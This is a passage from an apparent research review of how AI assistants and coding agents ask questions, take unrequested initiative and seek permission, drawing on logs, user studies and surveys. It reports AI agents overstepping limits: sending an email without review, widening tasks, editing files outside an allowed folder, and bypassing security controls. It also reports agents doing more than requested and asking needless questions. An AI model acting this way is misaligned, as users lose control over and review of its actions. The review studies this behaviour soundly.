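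Keeping code does not prove that the developer approved of it. The share of code kept was higher, at 65.0%, in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, but the researchers note that these developers may have checked it less. The overall share had been 44.3% in April. Agents may have improved since then, but the sample also changed, as the number of projects more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

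### When Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies the same product using the company's private logs. Claude read samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns and grouped the reasons the agent had stopped or the user had interrupted it. The table shows the most common reasons.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
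|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
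| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the agent's stops were explicitly about vague or incomplete requests, although asking the user to choose between approaches can also settle something the user left open. Almost a third of users' interruptions supplied missing context or corrections. The agent may have been wrong not to ask in some of these cases, but the categories are too broad to show how many.

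Claude Code asked for clarification more often as tasks became harder. In the body of its article, Anthropic reports that Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In its summary, which the investment professionals' association CFA UK reposted, Anthropic reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Secondary accounts disagree about the "more than twice as often" finding because Anthropic made both comparisons.

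The increase suggests that Claude Code responds to uncertainty but does not show that its questions were useful. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as the planning stage may affect the rate.

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

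Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they dislike. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those who found the product useful. The figures don't show whether experienced users catch more of the agent's mistakes than they would by approving every step.

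Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells Claude Code and the article argues against rules that would require people to approve every action. Outsiders cannot inspect the logs, and Claude itself did the classification. SWE-chat provides a partial check, but it disagrees on one important point. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, while Baumann and colleagues found the reverse.

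Different definitions of a clarifying question may explain some of the difference. Baumann and colleagues illustrate clarifying questions with a tool that Claude Code uses to present structured options. If they counted only uses of that tool, they would have missed questions asked in ordinary text. The users also differ, since SWE-chat covers only developers who agreed to publish their sessions. Neither study establishes how often coding agents ask clarifying questions in general.

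Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used a model to attribute each significant decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. One reason agents can proceed without many questions may therefore be that many of the gaps they fill concern methods users are happy to leave to them.

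### Misunderstandings in ordinary chat

Misread requests and unrequested additions also appear in logs of ordinary chat. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat and WildChat with conversations in which a person played the assistant. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing them. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label the messages.

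| Type of message | AI assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for or gives clarification | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant does more than the user reasonably asked | 45% | 5% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User rewords an earlier request | 5% | 4% |

The human assistants asked clarifying questions no more often than the AI assistants, but their users corrected them much less. A low rate of clarifying questions therefore does not by itself show that an assistant is guessing badly. However, the human assistants asked more follow-up questions that built on what the user had said. The comparison is also rough because the human assistants' users had different tasks from the chatbots' users.

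Users' corrections are often brief. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) quotes a student telling ChatGPT, "no i mean without using boolean" (a true-or-false value in a program). Another student had to explain that ChatGPT should keep the whole essay but shorten it by about 300 words. Some users start a new session instead of correcting the assistant. In WildChat, users began 10.7% of sessions by rewording or correcting a request from the previous half hour.

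Misunderstandings also tend to follow one another. In WildChat, 12% of all user messages corrected or reworded something, compared with 30% of those sent after the user had just done so. Early misunderstandings may cause later ones, or some requests may be hard throughout.

These logs are old. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) estimated how newer models would behave by having them answer 2,000 single-message requests from WildChat. Model judges found silent assumptions in 15.8% of the original replies and 10.0% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the share of replies that gave the user more than the request called for rose from 17.2% to 27.9%. Newer models may therefore make fewer silent assumptions but more unrequested additions. However, Sonnet was one of the judges, and no user saw the new replies, so some of the additions might have been welcome.

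### Failures and successes that leave no trace

Users may never correct most problems in chat. Potts and Sudhof had models examine 100,000 English-language WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. They found a failure in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. One common type was the "silent mismatch", in which the assistant pursues a different goal from the user's but gives an answer plausible enough that the user doesn't point this out. Silent mismatches alone outnumbered all the failures the researchers classed as visible.

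Many users had little chance to object, because 63% of the conversations contained only one user message. In longer conversations, 50% of failures had no visible sign. A user who leaves after one answer may be dissatisfied or may have gotten what they needed.

When a user doesn't object, a model judge has to infer what the user wanted. Tang and colleagues found that this produces false alarms. Their first pass often flagged agent behaviour that the developer had not criticised. About 2,060 of the records they rejected described unrequested actions that drew no visible objection. Developers may have welcomed some of these actions and not noticed others. Discarding the records avoided guesswork but probably excluded some real overreach. Potts and Sudhof counted cases without objections, so their total may include failures that users did not mind.

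Counting objections also over-represents some users. A second study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), sorted WildChat users by their apparent skill with AI. Among conversations with failures, the failures were visible in 59% of those from the most skilled users and 12% of those from the least skilled. Part of this difference comes from how skill was measured, because the model judging it treated refining answers as a sign of skill and passively accepting them as a sign of lacking it.

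Anthropic's study of expertise supports the same conclusion for coding. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of them, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A count of corrections would miss many of the users who gave up, even though the agent may have served them worst. Forum complaints are similarly biased towards people who noticed a problem and chose to describe it.

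Success is even harder to see in the logs. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that in WildChat conversations with more than one user message, 26.51% of user messages retried a request with feedback on the last answer, while only 1.25% gave positive feedback. Users who like an unrequested addition and users who never notice it will usually both continue with the next task.

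## Studies of people working with assistants that take initiative

User studies let researchers ask people what they thought of an unrequested change, which logs don't allow. Researchers can also have the same person try an assistant that waits for instructions and one that doesn't. Most of these studies are small and short, and several recruited only students or programmers.

### When programmers want to be interrupted

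Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, ran an early controlled experiment on this with 18 computer science students. Each student wrote three small Python programs, using a different version of a GPT-4 assistant for each one:

- **PromptOnly** responded only to messages and to comments in the code.
- **CodeGhost** also started conversations and edited code on its own initiative.
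- **Codellaborator** took the same initiative but made its presence visible. It had its own cursor, with labels such as "Thinking...", and could attach a conversation to a particular line of code.

Students took an average of 34.5 seconds to read and understand each response from PromptOnly, compared with 19.8 seconds for CodeGhost and 18.7 for Codellaborator. Tasks still took just under 17 minutes on average, with no significant difference between versions. The paper's conclusion that the assistant's initiative made students more efficient therefore rests on the shorter reading times and on what students said in interviews.

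Students also felt more disrupted by the two versions that took initiative.

| Average rating out of 7 | PromptOnly | CodeGhost | Codellaborator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt disrupted | 1.56 | 4.61 | 3.78 |
| Aware of what the assistant was doing | 6.56 | 4.17 | 5.44 |

The signals of presence may have helped. Eight students said they made the assistant's actions easier to follow, although four found them distracting. But the difference in disruption between CodeGhost and Codellaborator could be due to chance. Codellaborator also organised conversations differently, so the ratings do not isolate the effect of the cursor.

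The assistants took the initiative 398 times. Students engaged with 53% of these interventions and ignored or missed 35%, while the other 12% disrupted their work. Engagement was highest after a student pasted in several lines of code (73%), wrote a comment (69%) or ran the program (67%). Comments were still an imperfect signal, because some students wrote them as notes to themselves and did not expect a reply.

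Taking the initiative worked less well at other moments. When a student finished a block of code, the assistant often just acknowledged it and offered more help, and students ignored about half of these messages. The assistant treated 30 seconds of inactivity as a sign that the student might be stuck. Students said they were usually thinking during these pauses and preferred to ask for help themselves if they couldn't solve the problem.

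The paper identifies writing new code as the stage with the most disruptions, 18 out of about 55. But this stage also accounted for 38% of interactions, so disruptions were not unusually frequent there. They were clearly rarer during debugging, which accounted for 26% of interactions but only four disruptions. A student who has just seen a program fail probably wants help and has an error message for the assistant to work on.

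Some students were uneasy even when the help was useful. One said that the more initiative the assistant took, the less the code felt like their own, and several worried about not understanding what it had written.

### Five days of suggestions at work

Professional developers working on their own projects may react differently from students doing set exercises. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied professional developers using Fleet, a code editor made by JetBrains, where some of the researchers work. They added a feature to Fleet that offered to improve the quality of a developer's code. Fifteen developers completed the study, using the feature for five working days.

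The feature made 229 offers at three kinds of moment:

- **After a commit**, when the developer had saved a finished set of changes to the project's history. Developers engaged with 52% of these 155 offers.
- **After an ambiguous prompt**, when the developer had asked the assistant to edit code but a model judged the request unclear. They engaged with 46% of 35 offers, dismissed 23% and ignored the rest.
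- **After a declined edit**, when the developer had just rejected a change by the assistant. They engaged with 31% of 39 offers and dismissed 62%.

One developer compared the offers that followed a rejected edit to advertising, although a rejection suggests that the assistant misjudged what the developer wanted and that a follow-up might help. Developers were more receptive after a commit, perhaps because they had finished one piece of work and had not started the next. This fits the students' preference for help after running a program. But the assistant also offered a different kind of help after a commit, a review of the finished changes, so timing may not be the only reason developers were more receptive.

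"Engaged" means only that the developer opened the suggestion. In the final survey, 27% of developers rated the suggestions as reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. They gave the system an average usability score of 72.8 out of 100, which is above average for software. But with so few people, the true average could plausibly be from 64 to 82. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have been rating the whole AI assistant and not just the new feature.

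Developers also responded faster to code the assistant suggested unprompted (45 seconds on average) than to code they had asked for (101 seconds). The unprompted suggestions were more often changes the developer could apply directly, while the requested code included more examples to study and adapt. This difference in format may explain much of the difference in response time.

The number of machines using the feature fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth. Engagement rates stayed steady, but that may be because people who disliked the offers stopped using the feature. All the participants came from JetBrains' research panel and already used AI tools regularly, so they were probably more open to this kind of help than most developers.

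### Whether people mind clarifying questions

A clarifying question also interrupts the user, but its purpose is to help the assistant do what the user asked. In *Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution*, Tix and Binsted ran a pilot study of how people react to such questions. Eight people asked GPT-3.5 for a total of 14 short documents, such as letters. It asked each person three questions, then wrote one version of each document using the answers and another from the original request alone.

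On a five-point scale, participants rated the first version 4.46 for closeness to what they had hoped for and the second 4.08. Both scored 4.31 for quality. With so few participants, the gap in closeness ratings is not evidence of a real difference. Participants did not seem annoyed by the questions, and several said the questions gave them new ideas. They saw little point in supplying details such as their name, which they could easily add later.

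In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, Tix (2024) repeated the experiment with 65 people, three models and questions meant to be more thought-provoking. This time people preferred the version that used their answers in 41 of 71 cases and the other version in 25, with no preference in five. In the 36 cases where people revised a document, the preference narrowed to 18 against 13 and was no longer significant. Of the participants, 59% disagreed that it was annoying to answer questions after explaining what they wanted, and 84% said they would answer questions if that led to better results.

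These results probably make the questions look somewhat better than they were. People abandoned 14 of the 89 documents they started, and those who disliked the questions may have been more likely to leave. Tix also used different prompts to generate the two versions. The prompt for the version that used the answers included an instruction to add "creative original insights", which could have made that version more appealing whatever the user had answered.

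### How questions affect checking

The newest and largest of these experiments found a drawback that has little to do with annoyance. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip, each with three firm requirements. Half the participants received a plan straight away. The other half first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences, then received a plan that followed those preferences. Everyone saw one correct plan and two that each broke a requirement.

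| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading a plan | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The assistant's questions made people more satisfied, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. But people who answered questions read the plans faster and accepted more of the faulty ones. They also reported less need to double-check the assistant's work, although their general trust in the assistant was not significantly higher.

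Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. Without questions, the assistant had to choose between the possible preferences at random, so its plans suited people less well. The share of plans that people wanted to change because of a personal preference fell from 19% to 11% when the assistant asked first. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty plans was about the same in both groups, at 22 and 24 percentage points. Questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any plan, without making them much worse at telling correct plans from faulty ones.

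People who had answered questions accepted 60% of plans with a mistake in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. In one scenario, the user needs a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant asks whether they want to install it themselves or have someone else do it. The faulty plan follows the user's answer but takes two weeks. Users who see their answer reflected in the plan may assume that the assistant has handled that part correctly.

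The earlier calculation of when a question is worth asking does not include this effect. An assistant that asks about one detail may need to check the related requirements more carefully itself, because the user is less likely to. The effect could be smaller when people have more to lose, since nobody in this experiment faced the consequences of the plan they chose.

### Which questions are tiring

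Two or three questions in a session may not tire anyone. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) examined longer exchanges in *Ask Less, Ask Better* by having two professional annotators compare pairs of transcripts of agents handling customer-service tasks. The researchers gave each question a penalty that increased if it was hard to read or not worth asking, such as when the user had already given the answer or the agent could have looked it up.

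When two conversations had the same number of questions and the annotators found one more tiring, they chose the one with the higher cost 75% of the time. Scores for whether the questions were worth asking predicted their choices almost as well on their own (74%), while question length predicted them little better than chance (57%). The annotators were reading conversations with simulated users, so this is only indirect evidence of how tired a real user would be.

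Agents may often ask needless questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test with simulated users, 53% of the 609 questions agents asked were about requirements the user had already stated.

### Sending an email that the user asked for

In the studies so far, users could reject whatever the assistant produced, but they can't reject an email after an agent has sent it. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates used an agent called OpenClaw for five tasks in a 45-minute session. After each task, they rated how well it had gone, how much they trusted the agent and how strongly they wanted it to ask before acting.

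| Task | Success, out of 5 | Trust, out of 5 | Wish for prior approval, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which files to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students trusted the agent least on the email task, where they also had by far the strongest wish to approve its actions first. All 20 complained that it had sent the email without asking, although most thought the content was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but wishes it had asked for approval first. They distinguish it from dissatisfaction with a mistake and from confusion about what the agent did.

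The email is a weak example of an agent exceeding its authority, because the task, read literally, authorised the agent to "draft and send" it. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email, but still thought the agent should have waited for someone to review the text.

The student's objection still makes sense. Someone who asks an agent to write and send an email has to give permission before seeing the text. They may want to email the professor but object to some of the wording. A preview would let them check it with little effort, and 15 of the 20 students wanted better previews. Their reaction supports OpenAI's rule of sometimes confirming even explicit requests.

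It is also unclear how much of the dissatisfaction was about permission. The email task had the lowest success rating and the lowest trust, so some students may have wanted a preview because they thought the email could be better. The study did not directly ask students whether they wished the agent had not sent the email, so the researchers inferred regret from their comments and ratings.

In the scheduling task, the agent more clearly did something nobody requested when it saved the schedule as a file. This surprised eight students, and one complained that the agent hadn't mentioned the file. Yet the average wish for prior approval on this task was only 2.55, so most students might have been satisfied with a note afterwards for a harmless addition like this.

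All the students did the tasks in the same order, with the email task second, so the agent's first action outside the folder may have seemed especially surprising. The email also went to a test account. Pochampally and colleagues argue that people would object more strongly if the recipient were real, and that less technical users would be at least as cautious. The first claim is plausible, but the study provides no evidence for the second because every participant was studying computing.

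### What people approve when an agent asks

An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides a partial check on the second claim. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and other errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. When participants had to approve or refuse every action, they approved those seven 40% of the time.

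People outside software are therefore not always cautious. But Yan counts any action the task did not call for as overreach, even one the user might welcome. Once the user knowingly approves such an action, it is better described as unrequested help. The experiment cannot show how many approvals were careless.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the email stood out because people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, rather than whenever the stakes are high. Their main evidence is that students were relaxed about the submission check, which had the highest stakes. But the agent only gave advice in that task, so the result may just show that people are more wary of actions than of advice. The researchers accept that they cannot separate these explanations.

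| Action beyond the task | Approved when participants reviewed every action |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

Privacy and usefulness probably matter too, since neither visibility to others nor reversibility explains these figures by itself. Participants approved the call four times as often as the public post, although both reach other people, perhaps because the call helped with the trip and revealed little. They were as willing to let the agent permanently delete a file as to let it read their bank transactions, although reading them changes nothing. Only 34 people were in this group and nothing real was at stake,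 so small differences between the actions mean little.

### How much control users want

Yan also tested whether setting rules in advance would protect people better. A second group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until later. When the agent then asked about an action beyond the task, they approved it 67% of the time.

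The group that set rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the actions that went beyond the task than the group that reviewed everything. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, but the experiment did not test this. Assignment was not fully random, because later recruits all went into the group that set rules. Participants felt about equally in control under both arrangements, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how many of an agent's actions beyond the task will go unblocked.

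The studies gave people very different amounts of control over very different actions, which limits how far their results can be compared.

| Study | Participants and duration | When the assistant took initiative | Visible to others? | What the user could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu, Xia and colleagues | 18 students, 90 minutes | While the student was coding | No | Ignore messages or reverse edits |
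| Kuo and colleagues | 15 developers, five working days | After a commit, unclear prompt or rejected edit | No | Decide whether to open each suggestion |
| Zheng and colleagues | 180 people, about 17 minutes | Before giving a plan | No | Ask for changes to the plan |
| Pochampally and colleagues | 20 students, 45 minutes | During each task | The email was | Nothing once the agent had sent the email |
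| Yan | 113 people, about 11 minutes | Throughout a simulated day | Some actions were | Approve or refuse, or set rules |

In the two programming studies, the work was private and people could reject or undo the assistant's actions, so they mostly complained about when it interrupted. The students objected to losing the chance to review the email. A well-timed offer and a preview before sending therefore solve different problems, and an assistant that only learns when to interrupt could still send something the user would have wanted to change.

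Most of these studies lasted less than two hours, so they cannot show how preferences change once an assistant is no longer new. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), people chose whether an assistant called SpotMe would help directly, ask first or stay silent until they requested help. Some wanted it to take less initiative as they became more familiar with it, whereas in Anthropic's logs, experienced Claude Code users approved more actions automatically. One participant who preferred silence still wanted SpotMe to step in if they were "completely misinterpreting the data".

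## Surveys and reports of what users welcome and resent

Surveys ask people to imagine or remember an assistant's behaviour, so they can cover more people and situations than user studies. But people's answers may differ from how they would react at the time.

### Help that suggests the user needs it

Harari and Amir studied why people might reject unrequested help even when it is useful. Research on colleagues suggests that someone who steps in unasked can seem to doubt that the other person can do the job alone. Harari and Amir call the resulting feeling self-threat. They measured it by asking people to rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with five statements about the helper, such as that it made them question their competence or challenged their status.

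In their first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a client presentation as part of a consulting team. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. In the unrequested version, a pop-up message began "Hey, let me help you with this" and asked for the data so that the helper could work on ideas for the next meeting. In the requested version, the worker wrote "Hey, can you help me with this?" and the helper agreed.

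| Scenario | Self-threat (1 to 7) | Willingness to accept help (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor, requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Taylor, unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT, requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT, unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 |

People found unrequested help more threatening than requested help from either helper, but the effect was much smaller for ChatGPT. Whether the user had asked accounted for 6.9% of the variation in self-threat with Taylor and only 0.8% with ChatGPT. The difference for ChatGPT was 0.33 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation. On average, people disagreed that ChatGPT's unrequested help was threatening and were willing to accept it.

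The gap was smaller for ChatGPT mainly because requested help from it was already more threatening than requested help from Taylor. Harari and Amir suggest that norms of give and take make it easier to accept a colleague's help but don't apply to AI in the same way.

The preregistered second experiment had 571 participants and used an imaginary PowerPoint add-on called PPointAI. One group asked it for help. Another received an offer that ended "Would you like me to proceed?" A third read "I took the liberty of helping you with this" and received a draft presentation.

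| Help from PPointAI | Self-threat (1 to 7) | Willingness to accept help (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| Offered | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| Provided | 2.84 | 5.08 |

The type of help accounted for 2.2% of the variation in self-threat. Both kinds of unrequested help were more threatening than requested help by roughly a third of a standard deviation and did not differ significantly from each other.

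Asking first may still make a difference, because the two scenarios differed in more than permission. Accepting the offer meant uploading data and waiting, whereas the other group already had a draft. That convenience may have made up for some of the annoyance at not being asked. A draft is also easy to ignore, unlike the sent email that caused the delegation regret Pochampally and colleagues described.

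Harari and Amir conclude that self-threat made people less willing to accept help. People who felt more threatened were less willing, by 0.42 points per point of self-threat in the first experiment and 0.47 in the second. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of help, not how threatened people felt, so something else, such as a general dislike of AI, could explain both the feeling of threat and the reluctance to accept help.

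Self-threat also seems to explain only part of the drop in willingness. On a rough calculation from these figures, it accounts for about 0.14 of the 0.52-point drop with ChatGPT and about 0.22 of the 0.50-point drop when PPointAI offered help. People may also have disliked the interruption or wanted to keep control of the work, and Harari and Amir accept that such motives may operate alongside self-threat.

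The participants never received any help, so they could not judge its quality. They only predicted how they would act, and they might act differently in practice. Harari and Amir chose a presentation because other people judge it, and they note that this may have made the offered help more threatening than it would be in a private or routine task. The offers were also generic. A specific warning, such as one that the budget on slide four doesn't add up, might be more welcome because it is clearly useful, or less welcome because it points out a mistake.

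### When a voice assistant should speak up

At home, people have other reasons to mind an assistant that takes the initiative. *Expanding Speech Interaction for Domestic Activities* (Zargham, 2024) describes two studies in which people judged comic strips about Jay, a smart speaker that speaks without being asked. In the first, 47 people rated eight scenarios in an online survey. Their overall impression of a scenario was more closely related to how appropriate and pleasant they found Jay's behaviour than to how useful they found it. They liked reminders best and generally preferred scenarios in which the user was alone.

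In the second study, 15 people ranked nine scenarios for usefulness, appropriateness and invasiveness, and explained their choices in interviews. Xuan, Wu and colleagues later repeated the study with simulated participants in *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025). The table compares the median ranks, where 1 means most useful or most invasive and 9 means least.

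| Why the assistant speaks | Usefulness, people | Usefulness, simulated | Invasiveness, people | Invasiveness, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Health risk | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Meeting reminder | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Technical support | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Cooking inspiration | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Nudge towards better habits | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fact checking | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
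| Settling a disagreement | 8 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Giving away an answer | 9 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

People ranked an emergency as the most useful and least invasive reason for an assistant to speak unprompted. They ranked settling a disagreement as the most invasive and nearly the least useful. A health warning ranked second for usefulness but in the middle for invasiveness. Zargham uses the term "proactivity dilemma" for cases like this, where people find the same intervention both helpful and intrusive.

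Rankings show only which scenarios people preferred to others. A meeting reminder could come third even if most participants would rather not have it. The sample was also small. A smart speaker is an unusually intrusive assistant because everyone in the room hears it and it has to keep listening to know when to speak. In the first study, 12 people doubted that their privacy would be safe even if the device processed what it heard locally. A written suggestion in a chat window raises fewer of these problems.

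In most situations, the interviewees expected Jay to ask permission before starting a conversation. Zargham proposes that the assistant first signal that it has something to say, name the topic once the user agrees, and go ahead only if the user agrees again. In an emergency, it could skip or combine these steps. Two requests for permission seem excessive for a minor suggestion, since answering them could take more effort than hearing the suggestion.

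This preference for being asked is compatible with Harari and Amir's finding that an offer was no less threatening than automatic help. Asking first lets people avoid an interruption, but it still suggests that they need help. Some of Zargham's interviewees had reactions that resembled self-threat. They found it insulting when Jay corrected someone, or felt patronised when it suggested that they stop binge-watching. When several people were present, they wanted a chance to solve a problem themselves before Jay stepped in, except in an emergency.

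Wording may help, but it is hard to get right. Interviewees wanted Jay to be polite and to suggest rather than instruct. In a further study, Zargham and colleagues added humour to Jay's remarks. The humour did not consistently make the remarks seem more useful or less invasive, and half the participants disliked the jokes.

### Why simulated participants are a poor substitute

Xuan and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants in ten earlier studies, including both of those about Jay, and concluded that it reproduced their main findings. In the ranking study, the simulated participants agreed with people about emergencies. But people had ranked settling a disagreement 1, the most invasive, while the simulated participants gave it a median rank of 6. The simulation therefore missed the result that a developer would most want such a test to catch.

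Simulated participants were also too receptive in other studies. Xuan and colleagues report that they often responded when an assistant approached them in situations where real users ignored it, put off responding or declined. A developer who relied on simulated participants could overestimate how often people want an assistant to speak up.

The evidence that the simulated findings closely match the original ones is weaker than it looks. The average similarity between GPT-4o's summaries of the two was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match, but summaries can share themes and still differ on which intervention is worst. In the survey of 47 people, the simulated median ratings matched the real ones exactly in seven of eight scenarios. The studies of Jay came out in 2021 and 2022, so GPT-4o's training data may have included their results.

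### What people complain about

Complaints show what real agents did that bothered users enough to write about. *Babysitting AI Agents* collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of these posts and sorted them into 23 categories. The table shows the two most common categories and the three most relevant to scope and permission.

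| What the agent did | Reports | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Broke an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Widened the task without permission | 498 | 7.5% |
| Acted without asking when it should have | 276 | 4.2% |
| Asked needlessly | 81 | 1.2% |

These shares are percentages of the failures people described, not of the tasks agents carried out, so they do not show how often agents fail. If agents had completed ten times as many tasks without a problem, the 7.5% would be the same.

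The shares do not show which failures are most common, because forum complaints overrepresent problems that users noticed and thought worth describing. Complaints about agents that failed to ask outnumbered complaints about agents that asked needlessly by more than three to one. This may be because agents ask too little, or because few people bother to post about an unnecessary question that took ten seconds to answer.

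About three-quarters of the posts that described a failure came from three coding communities, and almost half came from one of these, which is devoted to Claude. The language model found only about two-thirds of the failures human annotators identified in a test sample. If it missed some kinds of failure more often than others, the shares would be wrong even for the posts studied.

The categories also overlap with disobedience. In one scenario based on the posts, a user tells an agent to work only in the folder for a payments service, and the agent edits a settings file in another project. The paper counts this as widening the task, but the agent also broke an explicit limit. The session logs that Tang and colleagues studied present the same difficulty.

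### What users remember and what they have experienced

*Babysitting AI Agents* surveyed 73 experienced users of agents in July and August 2026, about three-quarters of whom worked in software engineering or research. It first asked each person to describe a time when an agent had gone wrong. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the paper studies, and their answers covered 14 of the paper's 23 categories.

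Each person then read descriptions and short scenarios for five categories of failure and said whether they had experienced each one. Each of the 23 categories had happened to at least one person. For example, 13 of 16 people had used an agent that flattered them or apologised too much, although nobody had mentioned this from memory.

The number of people who had experienced a type of failure was almost unrelated to how often people recalled it unaided or to the number of complaints about it on Reddit. This is another reason not to treat the Reddit shares as rates. But only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so a real relationship might not have shown up. The first question also asked for just one story, and people probably chose the most memorable.

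Participants rated needless questions as one of the least serious failures, with an average of 1.93 out of 5. They rated bypassing a security control (4.24) and exposing private information (4.14) as the most serious. They were also least likely to delegate a similar task again after an agent bypassed security, rating their likelihood at 2.14 out of 5.

People tended to rate the more serious failures as harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61. Acting without necessary permission was rated both more serious and harder to notice than average. Since users can't miss a needless question, they may underestimate how often agents overreach compared with how often they ask too much. Only five of 17 people reported that an agent had bypassed a security control, but this may have happened to others without their knowledge.

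Users may keep delegating after an agent oversteps. One participant discarded all of an agent's changes and redid the intended fix by hand, but called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. This person had since become "very explicit about scope boundaries" and now checked the agent's changes instead of trusting its summary.

### Whether imagined reactions predict real ones

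The same survey offers some evidence on how far to trust studies based on imagined scenarios. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious, on the five-point scale, than people who thought it plausible but had not experienced it. They were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate afterwards and thought the failure was easier to notice.

The paper compares this to research on risk, in which people give more weight to a danger they have read about than to one they have experienced. If the same is true of unrequested help, the scenarios used by Harari and Amir and by Zargham may make people seem more resistant than they would be in practice.

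Other explanations are possible. The survey recruited people who still used agents often, so it would have missed anyone who had given up on them after a bad experience. Also, respondents who had experienced a failure rated their own most recent case, while the others read an example, which may have been worse, and then rated that type of failure in general.

People who imagine a single offer could also underestimate how annoying unrequested help is, because repeated offers may be harder to tolerate than the first. Kuo and colleagues, for example, found that use of the suggestion feature they tested fell over five days. Scenario studies are therefore probably better at showing which kinds of initiative people prefer than at predicting how strongly they will react.

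People who had only imagined a failure were also more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one more often suggested giving clearer instructions or checking the work themselves. The experienced users may have learned what works, or they may have chosen what was easiest to do.

### What the wider public would hand over

Polls of the general public suggest that people want AI to assist with important decisions but not to make them alone. In Rutgers' 2026 survey *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 34% of respondents would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final decision, and 26% would let it assist with parole decisions. Institutions make these decisions about people, so the results are only loosely relevant to a personal assistant.

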